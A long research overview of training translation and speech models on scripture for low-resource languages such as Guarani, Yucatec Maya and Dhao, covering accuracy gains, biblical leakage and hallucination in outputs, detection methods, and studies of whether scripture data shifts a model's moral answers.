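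Developers who can't pay translators can make training text with a bilingual dictionary. Marashian and colleagues took English sentences about medicine or government and replaced each word with its dictionary equivalent, keeping the English word order. Training on these sentence pairs raised average BLEU from 1.29 to 13.47 on medical text and from 0.85 to 5.76 on government text. The translation of the eye-ointment sentence was now about eye medicine, although it had "infusion" instead of "ointment".

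The gain came with worse grammar. In a human evaluation of 25 Polish sentences, the method conveyed more of the meaning, but its output was often ungrammatical, and the team warns against using it for medical advice. They built their dictionaries by using Google Translate on the 5,000 most frequent words in their collected text. Many low-resource languages have no such dictionary, so the method would probably work less well for them.

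### Training in two steps

Developers who have both scripture and everyday text can mix them from the start, or train on scripture first and finish with everyday text. In Guarani, both methods gave a BLEU of 15 on everyday sentences. On Matthew, the mixed model scored 28 and the two-step model only 11, because the second round of training had partly overwritten the first. That loss hardly matters to someone who wants to translate everyday language.

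Domingues and colleagues also tried a much larger first stage of training, using more than 160,000 translation pairs from New Testament verses in 39 Indigenous languages, most of them spoken mainly in Brazil. This did not improve the model's results on everyday Guarani sentences.

The African experiments are a broader test because they cover 16 languages and use the same news sentences in every version. The scores below are average BLEU on news.

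| Training text | Into African languages | Out of African languages |
|---|---|---|
| News only | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Religious text and news together | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Religious text, then news | 16.3 | 19.0 |
| Both together, then news | 16.7 | 19.7 |

Religious text raised scores by at most 2 points on average, even though some languages had hundreds of thousands of sentences. Mixing it into the training data didn't help when the model was translating into an African language. Training on news last did help, perhaps because the model could learn words and grammar from the religious text and then adjust its style.

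The averages combine very different results. Setswana and Swahili each had about 870,000 religious sentences. Mixing these with news raised the Setswana score from 24.7 to 29.0 but lowered the Swahili score from 26.7 to 23.3. Before any fine-tuning, M2M-100 could already translate into Swahili fairly well (20.1) but could barely translate into Setswana (1.1). Swahili also had about 31,000 news sentences, compared with 2,100 for Setswana. Religious text plausibly helps most when a model has little other text in the language to learn from.

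Hausa doesn't fit this explanation. The model could hardly translate it beforehand (0.4) and had only about 3,100 news sentences, yet adding religious text lowered the Hausa score from 16.0 to 12.9. Training on news last recovered most of the loss in Hausa and all of it in Swahili, so two-step training is the safer choice when a developer can't tell in advance whether religious text will help or hurt.

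### Why the Guarani and Yucatec results seem to conflict

A recent experiment on Yucatec Maya appears to contradict the Guarani one, in which a training mixture that was two-thirds Bible beat one with no Bible data. *On the Ethics and Linguistic Impacts of Using the Bible* (2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, fine-tuned two models to translate Yucatec Maya into Spanish. The seven training mixtures ranged from no Bible data to only Bible data. For TowerInstruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, quality fell with every increase in the Bible's share. T5S, a model pretrained on Spanish, followed roughly the same pattern. Quality fell even though the output hardly drifted towards biblical Spanish.

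A researcher can raise the Bible's share of a dataset by adding verses to a fixed set of everyday sentences, or by replacing everyday sentences with verses while keeping the total size fixed. Domingues and colleagues added verses, training their mixed model on all 3,155 everyday sentences used for the everyday-only model plus 6,340 verses.

Judging by the study's own figures, the Guarani score would probably have fallen as the Bible's share rose, as the Yucatec scores did, if verses had replaced everyday sentences instead of being added to them. If two-thirds of the 3,155 pairs had been verses, about 1,050 everyday sentences would have remained. A model trained on 1,000 everyday sentences scored 7, which is 4 points below the model trained on all 3,155. The 2,100 or so verses would have had to make up those 4 points to match the full set's score, but in the real experiment it took 6,340 verses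 to add 4 points.

The thesis varied both the proportion and the quantity of Bible data, and its abstract doesn't state how many everyday sentences each mixture contained. If verses replaced everyday sentences, the two studies are compatible. This explanation fits less well with the thesis's finding that neither model improved when it was given larger amounts of mostly biblical text. If those larger sets also included more everyday sentences, the extra sentences should have helped.

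Differences between the base models may explain some of this. The German-to-English translator had to learn all its Guarani from fewer than 10,000 pairs, so even biblical Guarani supplied words and endings it lacked. TowerInstruct has more than twenty times as many parameters and may have learned some Maya during pretraining. If so, it would resemble M2M-100 with Swahili, where adding religious text did more harm than good. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't obviously apply to T5S.

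Both studies translated from an Indigenous language into a European one, so translation direction can't explain the disagreement. Because none of their models generated Guarani or Maya, the studies also can't show the quality of translation into those languages.

An experiment to settle the matter would need fairly few resources. Researchers could add verses in stages to a fixed set of everyday sentences, then repeat this with the total amount of text held constant, using the same base models for both languages. Until someone does this, the Yucatec result is a good reason not to replace everyday text with scripture, but a weaker reason not to add scripture to it.

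### Searching scripture for examples in Dhao

A model trained on one part of the Bible can translate another part poorly. In *Context Volume Drives Performance*, Setiawan, Merx and Lau (2026) studied Dhao, an Indonesian language with fewer than 5,000 speakers that has a New Testament and a translation of Genesis. They fine-tuned NLLB on the New Testament and used it to translate the first 500 verses of Genesis from English.

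In the held-out New Testament verses, 8.1% of the English words did not appear in the training verses, compared with 25.9% in Genesis. These percentages therefore measure the change of subject more directly than they measure the number of unfamiliar Dhao words. The chrF++ score fell from 36.17 on the held-out verses to 27.11 on Genesis. A weather forecast or a phone manual would presumably be even harder to translate.

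As a remedy, a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, corrects the first one's drafts. For each word in the English verse, a program searches the English text of the New Testament and of a Dhao grammar book for the same or a similar word. It collects up to ten English-Dhao sentence pairs per word, or about 137 for a typical verse. Gemini then receives the English verse, the draft, these examples and a Dhao word list of about 2,400 entries, with instructions to correct the draft only where necessary.

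Gemini translated into Dhao very poorly without examples, but it could spot obvious failures in draft translations. It corrected drafts that repeated one word endlessly, and one in which King David, instead of the Lord, comes down to see the tower of Babel.

The corrected drafts scored 35.21, close to NLLB's 36.17 on New Testament verses. Setiawan and colleagues say this recovers the lost performance, which slightly overstates the result because the two scores come from different verses. The spBLEU score recovered less fully, rising from 7.66 to 19.88, compared with 25.19 on the New Testament.

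Scripture supplied most of the useful examples. Without the word list, the system scored 35.28 when it searched both books and 35.01 when it searched only the New Testament. Fine-tuning had evidently failed to capture a lot of usable information in those verses. But a search can only find words that somebody has already translated, so searching the New Testament won't find a modern word like "password" in Dhao. Setiawan and colleagues did not test the method on everyday sentences, and they list health and news text as a next step.

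Adding the 1,011 example sentences from the Dhao grammar book to the fine-tuning data slightly lowered the Genesis score, to 26.62, whereas adding 300 dictionary sentences had nearly doubled the Kiriol score. The most likely reason is that the Kiriol sentences resembled the test sentences and the Dhao ones didn't. A few hundred extra sentences are valuable when they match what people want to translate, and developers have to ask those people what that is.

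### How much the scores can show

Translation quality in these studies is very uneven. The mixed Guarani model has an average BLEU of 15 across the 300 test sentences, with a standard deviation of 17, so most of its translations are bad and a minority of good ones raises the average. Both the mixed and the everyday-only model translated "long ago there lived a giant" perfectly, but this seems to reflect a stock opening learned from other stories more than general ability.

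With 300 sentences, that spread gives an uncertainty of about 1 point in the average, so the 4-point advantage over everyday text alone is unlikely to be due to which sentences the team happened to choose. Scores also vary by chance between training runs. Over five runs, the best Kiriol mixture averaged 13.06 for translation from Portuguese, with a standard error of 3.02. A difference of a point or two between single runs of small models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

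Most of the models are also small or old by late-2026 standards, and the exact scores would probably change with newer ones. A large general-purpose model may need far less scripture to learn a language's grammar.

Every experiment here gave the model a sentence to translate. The source sentence keeps the output roughly on its subject, yet the scripture-trained models still turned pigs into bread and ointment into punishment. A chatbot answering a question in Guarani has no source sentence to follow. Scripture might influence its answers more strongly, or pretraining on other languages might outweigh that influence. Few researchers have tested open-ended writing by current large models in these languages, and translation scores can't show which happens.

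## Scripture wording in the output of models and products

In 2018, Reddit users noticed that Google Translate could turn nonsense into religious prophecy. Typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori to English produced a message that began "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and went on to the end times and the return of Jesus. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that repeating "ag" in Somali produced phrases about cubits, the "name of the LORD" and the "sons of Gershon". The inputs had no religious content, which makes this an unusually clear case of leakage.

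Only some of the wording resembles the Bible. Exodus 27:18 mentions a hundred cubits, and Numbers 3:18 names the sons of Gershon. But Kelleher (2018), in *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, quotes an output that puts Gershon's tribe at 150,000 people, while Numbers 3:22 gives 7,500, so the system was apparently composing new sentences in a biblical style. The reference to the Doomsday Clock can't come from the Bible, because scientists invented the clock in 1947 as a symbol of the danger of nuclear war. It stood at three minutes to midnight in 2015 and 2016, so a recent religious magazine or website is a likelier source.

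Some users blamed demons, and others thought the text came from private messages. A Google spokesperson, Justin Burr, denied that the system had access to private messages and called the output "simply a function of inputting nonsense into the system". He declined to say whether the training data included religious texts. Alexander Rush, a Harvard researcher, told Motherboard that such a system learns to produce something that looks like human language "at all costs". If the input is very different from the training data, he said, the output will still be fluent but unrelated to the input. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies said the strangest results came from Somali, Hawaiian and Maori, which have little translated text, and guessed that Google had used the Bible as training data for them.

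Google more or less confirmed this guess in January 2019. Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, said in The Verge's *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language* that a system given gibberish typically produces something common in the target-language side of its training data. For some languages, the first translated material Google found was the Bible. If the data had been legal documents, he said, the system would have produced legalese. English text in general is varied, so the explanation works only if religious text made up much of the English half of the Maori–English training pairs.

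Hughes also said that Google was working to stop nonsense from producing sensible-looking sentences. There seem to be no published reports of the same behaviour in a current system, but this is weak evidence that the problem has gone away. One of the strange translations disappeared after Motherboard sent it to Google, and few people keep typing nonsense into a translator after the novelty wears off. A fix for nonsense input wouldn't necessarily prevent leakage when the input is a real sentence, which matters much more to people who rely on these systems.

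### Why nonsense produces scripture

A translation model estimates p(y | x), the probability of an output sentence y given an input sentence x. It writes the output one token at a time, and each token depends on the input and on the tokens already written:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

An ordinary Maori sentence makes some English outputs far more probable than others. Nineteen repetitions of "dog" give the model almost no information about which output is right, so p(y | x), the probability of output y given input x, is close to p(y), which is how common each output was in training.

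Suppose that 60% of the English sentences in a Maori–English corpus were religious. Given nonsense input, a system that picked outputs at random in proportion to their probability, p(y), would write religious text 60% of the time. But translation systems normally search for the most probable output, which can push the figure close to 100%. Hughes described the same effect with gender, where a system may make an occupation male every time if it is male in 60 to 70% of the training text. Scripture could be the most probable output even if it made up a minority of the corpus, because it repeats stock phrases that are each very common, while everyday sentences are more varied.

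Researchers call fluent output that is disconnected from the input a hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes detached hallucinations, whose meaning is unrelated to the input, from oscillatory ones, which repeat a phrase. The Guarani model that Domingues and colleagues trained only on scripture produced both. It translated "is your father at home?" as "but what do you want me to do for you", and a sentence about birds singing in the evening as "but the spirit of the spirit is in the spirit", followed by similar repetition.

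There is some direct evidence that models ignore the input when this happens. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes a way to measure how much each input token contributes to an output. The researchers induced hallucinations by adding a marker for an unknown word to the output the model was continuing, and found that the model then largely ignored the source sentence. Natural hallucinations may work differently. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) sets out a rival hypothesis, that the model relies on a few input tokens and neglects the others. In either case, most of the input has little effect, so the training data can influence the output more.

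Badly matched training pairs can make hallucinations more common. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) found in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* that specific patterns of corpus noise could produce both detached and oscillatory output. A verse paired with a very free translation is a mild form of such noise, because part of the translation has no counterpart in the verse.

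Models fall back on scripture wording to varying degrees. A model that learned Guarani from a few thousand verses can make some sense of a sentence about peccaries, but it gets almost no information from the main noun. It has to fill the gap with whatever is probable, which after scripture-only training is often bread, tombs or heaven.

### Translators that return whole verses

In the most extreme cases, a translation model returns memorised sentences instead of translating its input. *Fixing Rogue Memorization in Many-to-One Multilingual Translators of Extremely-Low-Resource Languages* (Cavalin, Domingues and colleagues, 2024) describes two models fine-tuned to translate New Testament verses from 39 Indigenous languages into English. One of them, mBART50, produced only 3,951 different outputs from 25,808 different test inputs, while separate mBART50 models for each language produced 24,351.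 When the Nheengatu input described the head of John the Baptist arriving on a platter, the combined model returned Mark 12:8, in which tenants throw a murdered man out of a vineyard.

The cause was repetition in the training data, where each English verse could appear up to 39 times, each time paired with a different language. The model could reduce its training loss by memorizing the English verses instead of learning 39 languages. To test this, the team replaced the repeated English text with ten different English Bible versions in a model for ten related languages. The number of different outputs from 7,498 inputs then rose from 6,405 to 7,464.

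They also measured memorisation directly. A program converted each output and each English training verse into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then recorded the distance from the output to the nearest verse, with zero meaning a copy. On test inputs, the average distance was between 0.14 and 0.17 for the models trained on all 39 languages, and between 0.62 and 0.64 for the single-language models.

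The test inputs were themselves Bible verses, so the model was right to produce scripture but produced the wrong verse, which isn't leakage in the strict sense. It shows that a model can produce fluent scripture with almost no help from its input. The same can happen with other texts. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) reports that the best model scored 77.9 BLEU on test items whose translations matched sentences in its training data. A program that only copied the best-matching training sentence scored 81.8 on those items and zero on uncontaminated ones.

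### Leakage in 300 Guarani translations

Domingues and colleagues looked for scripture wording in the output of their best Guarani-to-English translator, which they had trained on scripture and everyday sentences together. They read all 300 of its translations of everyday sentences against the correct versions, searched for words such as "God" and "disciples", and looked up some suspicious phrases online. They found 14 possible cases, or 4.7%. Two were obvious because they contained the word "Jesus". In one, "he killed three tapirs" became "he killed three of the jesus", and in the other, somebody could have bought a hat that would belong to Jesus.

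These percentages are uncertain because the sample is small. For a share p of n sentences, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval, with z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 of 300 sentences, the interval is (0.0467 + 0.0064 ± 0.0247) / 1.0128, or 2.8% to 7.7%. For the two obvious cases, it is 0.2% to 2.4%. The intervals account for chance in the selection of test sentences, but not for mistakes in judging them.

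Judgement probably matters more. The 14 include "a bagel of dust", although bagels don't appear in the Bible. They also include "small tree with adjective subordinate prayer", which is most likely a garbled grammatical note about a subordinate clause. The team had used a commercial service to translate the dictionary's Portuguese into English, and the Portuguese word *oração* means both "prayer" and "clause". On the other hand, a question about spilling tea became "do you not untie the strap of your sandals or sandals?". This echoes John the Baptist, who says he isn't worthy to untie the strap of Jesus's sandals, and it seems about as clearly biblical as the two cases that contain "Jesus".

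If the "prayer" came from a grammatical note, it leaked from a dictionary. The model trained only on everyday sentences similarly put "lit.", a dictionary's abbreviation for "literally", into a sentence about a wound. A small training set of any kind can leave traces like these, but traces of scripture are easier to notice and more likely to offend.

Nobody counted leakage in the Bible-free model over all 300 sentences. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024), a later account of the same project, repeats a comparison based on 15 sentences. The team judged all 15 outputs from the scripture-only model contaminated and none of the 15 from the Bible-free model. But by the Wilson formula, zero out of 15 is compatible with a true contamination rate as high as 20%.

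Knowing which model had produced each sentence may also have influenced the team's judgments. They counted "when he came to my house, he saw me" from the scripture-only model as contaminated, but did not mark "has a lot of faith in him" from the Bible-free model. They could have checked for this with little effort by mixing the 300 outputs from each model and judging them blind. If 1% of the Bible-free outputs had looked biblical, against 4.7% of the others, samples of this size would have had about an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

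Scriptural wording was also not counted in the output of the two-step model, which did equally well on everyday sentences. This model may produce less of it because its training ended with everyday text. If so, developers would have a good reason to prefer it.

### Biblical drift in Yucatec translations

The Yucatec Maya thesis, *On the Ethics and Linguistic Impacts of Using the Bible*, used automatic measures to look for drift towards biblical Spanish. One measure used BETO, a Spanish language model that can turn a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so if a translator's output drifts towards scripture, its embeddings should move closer to those of biblical text.

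The other measure looked for biblical n-grams, which are sequences of a few words, using log-likelihood ratios. These show how surprising a difference in frequency would be if two texts really used a phrase equally often. Suppose a phrase occurs 20 times in the output of a Bible-trained model and 5 times in the same amount of output from a Bible-free one. Equal use would predict 12.5 occurrences in each, so the statistic is approximately:

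2 × (20 × ln(20/12.5) + 5 × ln(5/12.5)) ≈ 9.6

For a single phrase, chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, but a program that tests thousands of phrases needs a higher threshold. A phrase that occurs once in one text and never in the other scores only 1.4, so the method can detect repeated use of a phrase but not a single odd sentence.

The thesis reports negligible semantic drift in every condition but one. The apparent conflict with the Guarani result may come from averaging, which can hide a few strong cases. If 5% of a model's sentences moved 0.3 closer to scripture on a similarity scale and the rest stayed put, the average would move by only 0.015. A researcher could reasonably call that negligible, even though a reader would find that one sentence in twenty sounded biblical.

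The models also differed. TowerInstruct and T5S were pretrained on a lot of Spanish and may have kept their ordinary Spanish better than the small Guarani translator kept its English. Testing all the models with both methods would show which explanation is right.

The one exception was T5S trained only on a subset of the Bible data. This is odd, because training on more of the Bible caused less drift. The smaller set may have taught T5S too little Maya to use the input, leaving it to produce the biblical Spanish it had just learned. The exception could also be chance, since it is only one of 14 conditions.

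### Religious words in Meta's speech recogniser

Speech recognition leaves a model much less choice of words, because the recording largely determines them. In *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's recogniser on New Testament readings in 1,107 languages. To test it for religious bias, they had it transcribe Wikipedia articles read aloud in 51 languages and compared the results with those of a recogniser trained on other Wikipedia readings.

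The team couldn't find speakers of most of the languages, so a program listed as suspicious every word whose share of the New Testament text was at least twice its share of Common Crawl. On average, the listed words' share of the output was 0.7 percentage points higher for the scripture-trained recogniser than for the other one. They were much rarer in the scripture-trained recogniser's output than in its training data.

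Most of the listed words were not religious. The English list included "you", "that" and "they". It also included "jesus", which both recognisers produced equally often, and "christ" and "lord", which neither produced. A Mongolian speaker found that most of the listed Mongolian words were ordinary vocabulary. Only two of the Persian words were religious, "Jesus" and a word for "spirit" or "ghost". The scripture-trained recogniser wrongly produced them four times in the whole test, and the other recogniser never did. But the scripture-trained recogniser also produced the Persian word for "hand" 15 times more often than the other did.

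The 0.7 points therefore reflect a little religious vocabulary and many ordinary mistakes. The comparison recogniser also had an advantage because its training data matched the test. Counting the listed words in the correct transcripts would have shown how often they should have appeared in the output. Pratap and colleagues fairly call the result a slight bias and admit that their method has low precision. The result is weak evidence about translation systems, and weaker still about chatbots, because both can vary their wording far more than a speech recogniser can.

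Guzmán and colleagues built text-to-speech systems from Bible recordings. These systems read aloud text that the user supplies, so scripture can affect only how they sound.

### Detecting a solemn register

Each of these methods finds some kinds of leakage and overlooks others.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of typical words (Pratap and colleagues) | Unexpected names and religious terms | Religious phrases made of common words |
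| Log-likelihood ratios for phrases (Yucatec thesis) | Scriptural phrases that recur | A phrase that occurs once, or in altered form |
| Sentence embeddings (Yucatec thesis) | Religious subject matter in new wording | Solemn wording about an ordinary subject; a few bad cases in a large sample |
| Distance to the nearest training verse (Cavalin and colleagues) | Copied and nearly copied verses | New sentences in a scriptural style |
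| Reading every output (Domingues and colleagues) | Allusions, tone and sense | Whatever the reader doesn't recognise |

A solemn, scriptural register is hardest to detect when it contains no religious words. The scripture-only Guarani model translated "is your father at home?" as "but what do you want me to do for you", which uses only ordinary words, so a list of religious terms would not catch it. Someone who knows the Gospels might recognise the question Jesus asks a blind man in Mark 10:51. An output such as "and it came to pass that the bus arrived" would be harder still to detect for a program based on meaning, because the sentence is about a bus.

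Reading the outputs is also the only one of these methods, as the researchers used them, that checks each output against what the input called for. Identifying leakage requires that comparison, because "Jesus" is correct in the translation of a hymn but not in a sentence about tapirs. Averages over a whole test set can hide the difference, particularly in communities where people use religious expressions in everyday speech.

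The register of the test sentences matters too. In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) built a translator between Portuguese and Nheengatu, an Amazonian language, mainly from Brazil's constitution, dictionaries, school books and similar texts. Only 0.2% of their corpus was religious. When they added transcribed conversation and more dictionary and school text, the chrF++ score on conversation rose by 24 to 27 points, but scores on written text barely changed, so a test on written text alone would have missed the improvement. The results also mean that a stiff register needn't come from scripture, so a study of leakage should compare a scripture-trained model with one trained on other formal text.

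Automatic methods for detecting scripture wording are weakest in the languages that depend most on scripture. Meta's word lists came from comparing the New Testament with a general collection of text. If most of a language's web pages are themselves Bible chapters, "Pharisee" will be about as common in the general collection as in the New Testament, and the program won't list it. The Guarani and Yucatec studies avoided this problem because their models wrote English and Spanish. To find out whether a model writing Guarani or Maya sounds like a sermon, researchers would need speakers to compare pairs of outputs, one from a model trained with scripture and one from a model trained without it, and say which sounds more like church.

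## Tests of whether scripture data shifts a model's values

*Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) excluded the Bible and all other religious text from its training data to avoid religious bias. It did not test whether the Bible would have caused such bias, and hardly any other study has.

A model's answers can reflect the style of scripture but not its morals, or the reverse. A chatbot could sound like a sermon while giving the same advice it gives in English, or it could use plain modern language to advise a woman to obey her husband. Here, a model's values are the pattern of its answers to moral questions, whether or not it believes anything.

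### Putting survey questions to a model

Researchers mostly test values with questionnaires written for people. In the World Values Survey, which runs in dozens of countries, people rate from 1 to 10 how important God is in their lives and how justifiable abortion is (*EthosGPT*, 2025). The current Moral Foundations Questionnaire uses responses to 36 statements to score care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers can compare a model with a country by calculating the share of answers on the approving side of each question, as in *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025).

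Chatbots often avoid answering questions about values, so researchers press them to answer. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) told models to choose one of the listed options and never to use words such as "cannot" or "unfortunately". A forced answer may not match the advice the model would give a user who asked for help.

Another method avoids asking for an opinion and compares the probabilities of two statements:

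score = log p("abortion is always justifiable") − log p("abortion is never justifiable")

If the approving statement is twice as probable, the score is 0.69. But it could be more probable only because "always" is the more common word. To reduce this problem, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) averaged the scores from five pairs of phrases, such as "right" and "wrong". Even so, all five models compared with the World Values Survey leaned towards approval on average, whereas the survey's respondents leaned clearly towards disapproval. The models were small and old, but the mismatch is a good reason not to treat such a score as a model's opinion.

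Questionnaires also need a baseline, because if a chatbot gives religious answers in Guarani, the Guarani Bible isn't necessarily the cause. In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models an English-language Pew Research Center questionnaire about religion. Most came out as somewhat or highly religious, and only one as "Solidly Secular".

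### Reading moral ratings from inside a model

Researchers can also look at how a model represents an action internally. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) used a method called MoralDirection. They put verbs with good or bad connotations into ten template questions, such as "Should I [verb]?", and averaged the embeddings for each verb. They then found the direction along which these averages differed most. Because every verb went into the same templates, this direction mostly separated good actions from bad ones. Any new phrase can then be rated by its position along this direction, from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good).

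In English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese, a multilingual model's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.74 to 0.86. However, the models relied heavily on individual words and often misread negation. Such a rating may therefore show that "kill" is a bad word without showing how the model would rate a sentence containing "do not kill".

A newer method tests whether such a direction affects the model's answers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's internal state over scenarios about one moral concern, such as authority, and subtracted the average for other scenarios. Adding the resulting direction to the internal state as the model ran shifted its moral judgements predictably. Across 14 models, they found that this moral structure emerges in pretraining and that later training changes parts of it. If the same is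 true of small languages, scripture could influence a model's moral representations before its developers begin to teach it how to behave.

### Fine-tuning on the Bible and the Quran

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They used mT5, an older multilingual model from Google, at 0.3, 0.58 and 1.2 billion parameters, and concentrated on the smallest. They fine-tuned separate copies on 2,000 sentences from the Bible, the Quran or Wikipedia, in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian. They fine-tuned other copies on English news from the New Yorker, Reuters or Fox News, and used 10,000 sentences in some runs. The training task was to fill in missing stretches of text and did not involve giving opinions.

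The team then gave the copies 237 questions adapted from the World Values Survey. Professional translators had put these into 13 languages: Bengali, Farsi, German, Greek, Indonesian, Korean, Malay, Romanian, Serbian, Tagalog, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. Each question was a sentence with a gap and two answers to fill it. For example, "It is __ to do interesting work" came with "important" and "unimportant". The answer to which the model assigned the higher probability counted as its response.

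Fine-tuning on the Bible or the Quran changed between 9% and 43% of the answers, depending on the languages involved. Wikipedia and news text changed between 7% and 35%, so most of the effect seems to come from fine-tuning on any text. Many of the changes may also be trivial. If a model gives "important" a probability of 51% and "unimportant" 49%, a shift of two points reverses its answer. Even the three sizes of mT5 differed from one another on about 20% of the questions.

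The sources seem to have differed most in how they affected answers about religious values. For each of the survey's categories, such as religious values or corruption, the team measured the share of answers that stayed the same after training on each source. They then correlated these shares between sources, and the correlations were lowest for religious values. This doesn't show that the Bible made the answers more Christian, because the measure doesn't record which way an answer changed. The 237 questions are also split among 11 categories, so an average category has only about 22, and one changed answer moves its share by almost 5 percentage points.

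Choenni and colleagues also got some information about direction by measuring how closely the model's answers in each language matched those of people in Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam, averaging over the fine-tuning languages. Training on the Bible raised the correlation between answers in Tagalog and those of Pakistanis by 0.23, and training on the Quran raised it by 0.26. Across all 52 combinations of test language and country, the changes from the two books had a correlation of about 0.9. But the books sometimes differed, as when the Bible raised the correlation between answers in German and those of Serbians by 0.26 and the Quran raised it by only 0.03.

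The two books therefore mostly shifted the answers in the same direction, perhaps because both are scripture and share many teachings, or perhaps because any further training would have had this effect. The same figures for Wikipedia text would help show which explanation is right.

Choenni and colleagues also estimated which training sentences contributed most to each changed answer. If the meaning of a verse had caused a change, the same verse should have mattered whether the model was trained in Russian or Korean. But when two training languages produced the same change, fewer than 5% of the 100 most influential sentences were translations of each other. They conclude that the meaning of the training text may not be the main cause of the shifts, and that the source of the text mattered less than the amount. This conclusion is reasonable, but such estimates are hard to check, and poor estimates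 would also make the sentences look unrelated.

The experiment can't settle whether scripture data shifts a model's values in small languages. All 13 test languages have at least 10,000 Wikipedia articles, so mT5 had already learned them from varied text, and a few thousand verses were a small addition. In a language whose only book is a New Testament, those verses would be nearly all the text the model had. But current models are far larger than mT5 and have learned much more from other languages, which could make their answers harder to shift.

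Liu and colleagues ran a related experiment in English, training GPT-2, another old model, on the Bible, the Quran, the Vedas and other religious texts. Training on the Bible raised its F1 score for recognising hate speech about religion from 53% to 62%, and training on the Vedas raised it to 67%. They did not repeat the values questionnaires on these versions. They also did not train a version on extra non-religious text, so the improvement may have nothing to do with religion.

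### Moral answers in different languages

Recent studies have mostly changed the language of the question rather than the training data. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives the example of wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

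They wanted to know whether such differences come from the language of the story or the language in which the model reasons, so they tested nine models in all four combinations of English and Chinese. Let Y(E, C) be the share of stories in which the model blames the narrator after an English story and Chinese reasoning. Then:

reasoning effect = ½ × (|Y(E, C) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(C, E)|)

The reasoning language had an average effect of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the story's language. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when instructed to. If a chatbot receives a question in Guarani but reasons in English or Portuguese, the Guarani Bible may have little influence on its verdict.

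Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models in six languages, partly on dilemmas that speakers of each language had also judged. The models matched the speakers' judgements best in English (F1 score 0.75) and worst in Arabic (0.47) and Hindi (0.32). Their reasoning varied less than their verdicts. In the model whose explanations the team analysed, weighing consequences was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were more common. Appeals to God's commands made up at most 3% of the reasoning in any language, including Arabic. So questions in the language of a largely religious population produced little religious reasoning, though none of the six languages depends on scripture for training text.

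The widest study is *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024). It tested 19 models on whom a self-driving car should save, using 460 scenarios in each of 107 languages, and compared their answers with 40 million human ones. Most models' answers varied by language, but the answers were no further from human opinion in languages with fewer speakers. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against a bias towards high-resource languages. But the number of speakers is a poor measure of how much text a language has, and the study didn't record how much of that text was religious.

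A model can also give religion more weight in a language with plenty of text besides scripture. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026), a model invented friendships among the same set of fictional Americans in four languages. Shared religion affected its choices considerably more when the prompts were in Hindi than in English, while the effect of shared politics hardly changed. If a similar result appeared in a language whose only text was a Bible, people would be tempted to attribute it to the Bible, though it could have another cause.

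No published test, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to have compared a model's moral answers before and after scripture training in a language whose text is mostly scripture. One obstacle is that the survey's latest wave exists in just over 50 languages, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), and includes only those that are the first language of at least 15% of a participating country's population. Most small languages therefore have no official questionnaire and no human answers to compare with a model's.

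### Explanations other than scripture

Putting scripture in a prompt can change a model's answers, at least temporarily. *FaithfulBench* (2026) cites experiments in which this raised larger models' scores on a test of virtue, but not smaller models'. Prompting is very different from training, though, because the verses are part of the input when the model answers and may serve as a hint about what the user wants.

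Values carried over from English are a strong rival explanation, since English usually makes up most of a model's training data. Hämmerl and colleagues found that German and Chinese moral ratings were closer to English ones in a multilingual model than in separate models for each language. The effect was small, and it didn't appear for Arabic or Czech. English could also be the source of a Christian slant. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes a study in which models simulated debates between followers of different religions, and the Christian won disproportionately often with prompts in Arabic, English and Russian.

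Developers' training after pretraining could hide an effect of scripture or produce something that looks like one. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), models rarely mentioned religion when asked for everyday ethical advice, averaging 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1. If developers have trained models to leave religion out, a model pretrained on scripture might also leave it out, even if the scripture had shifted its values.

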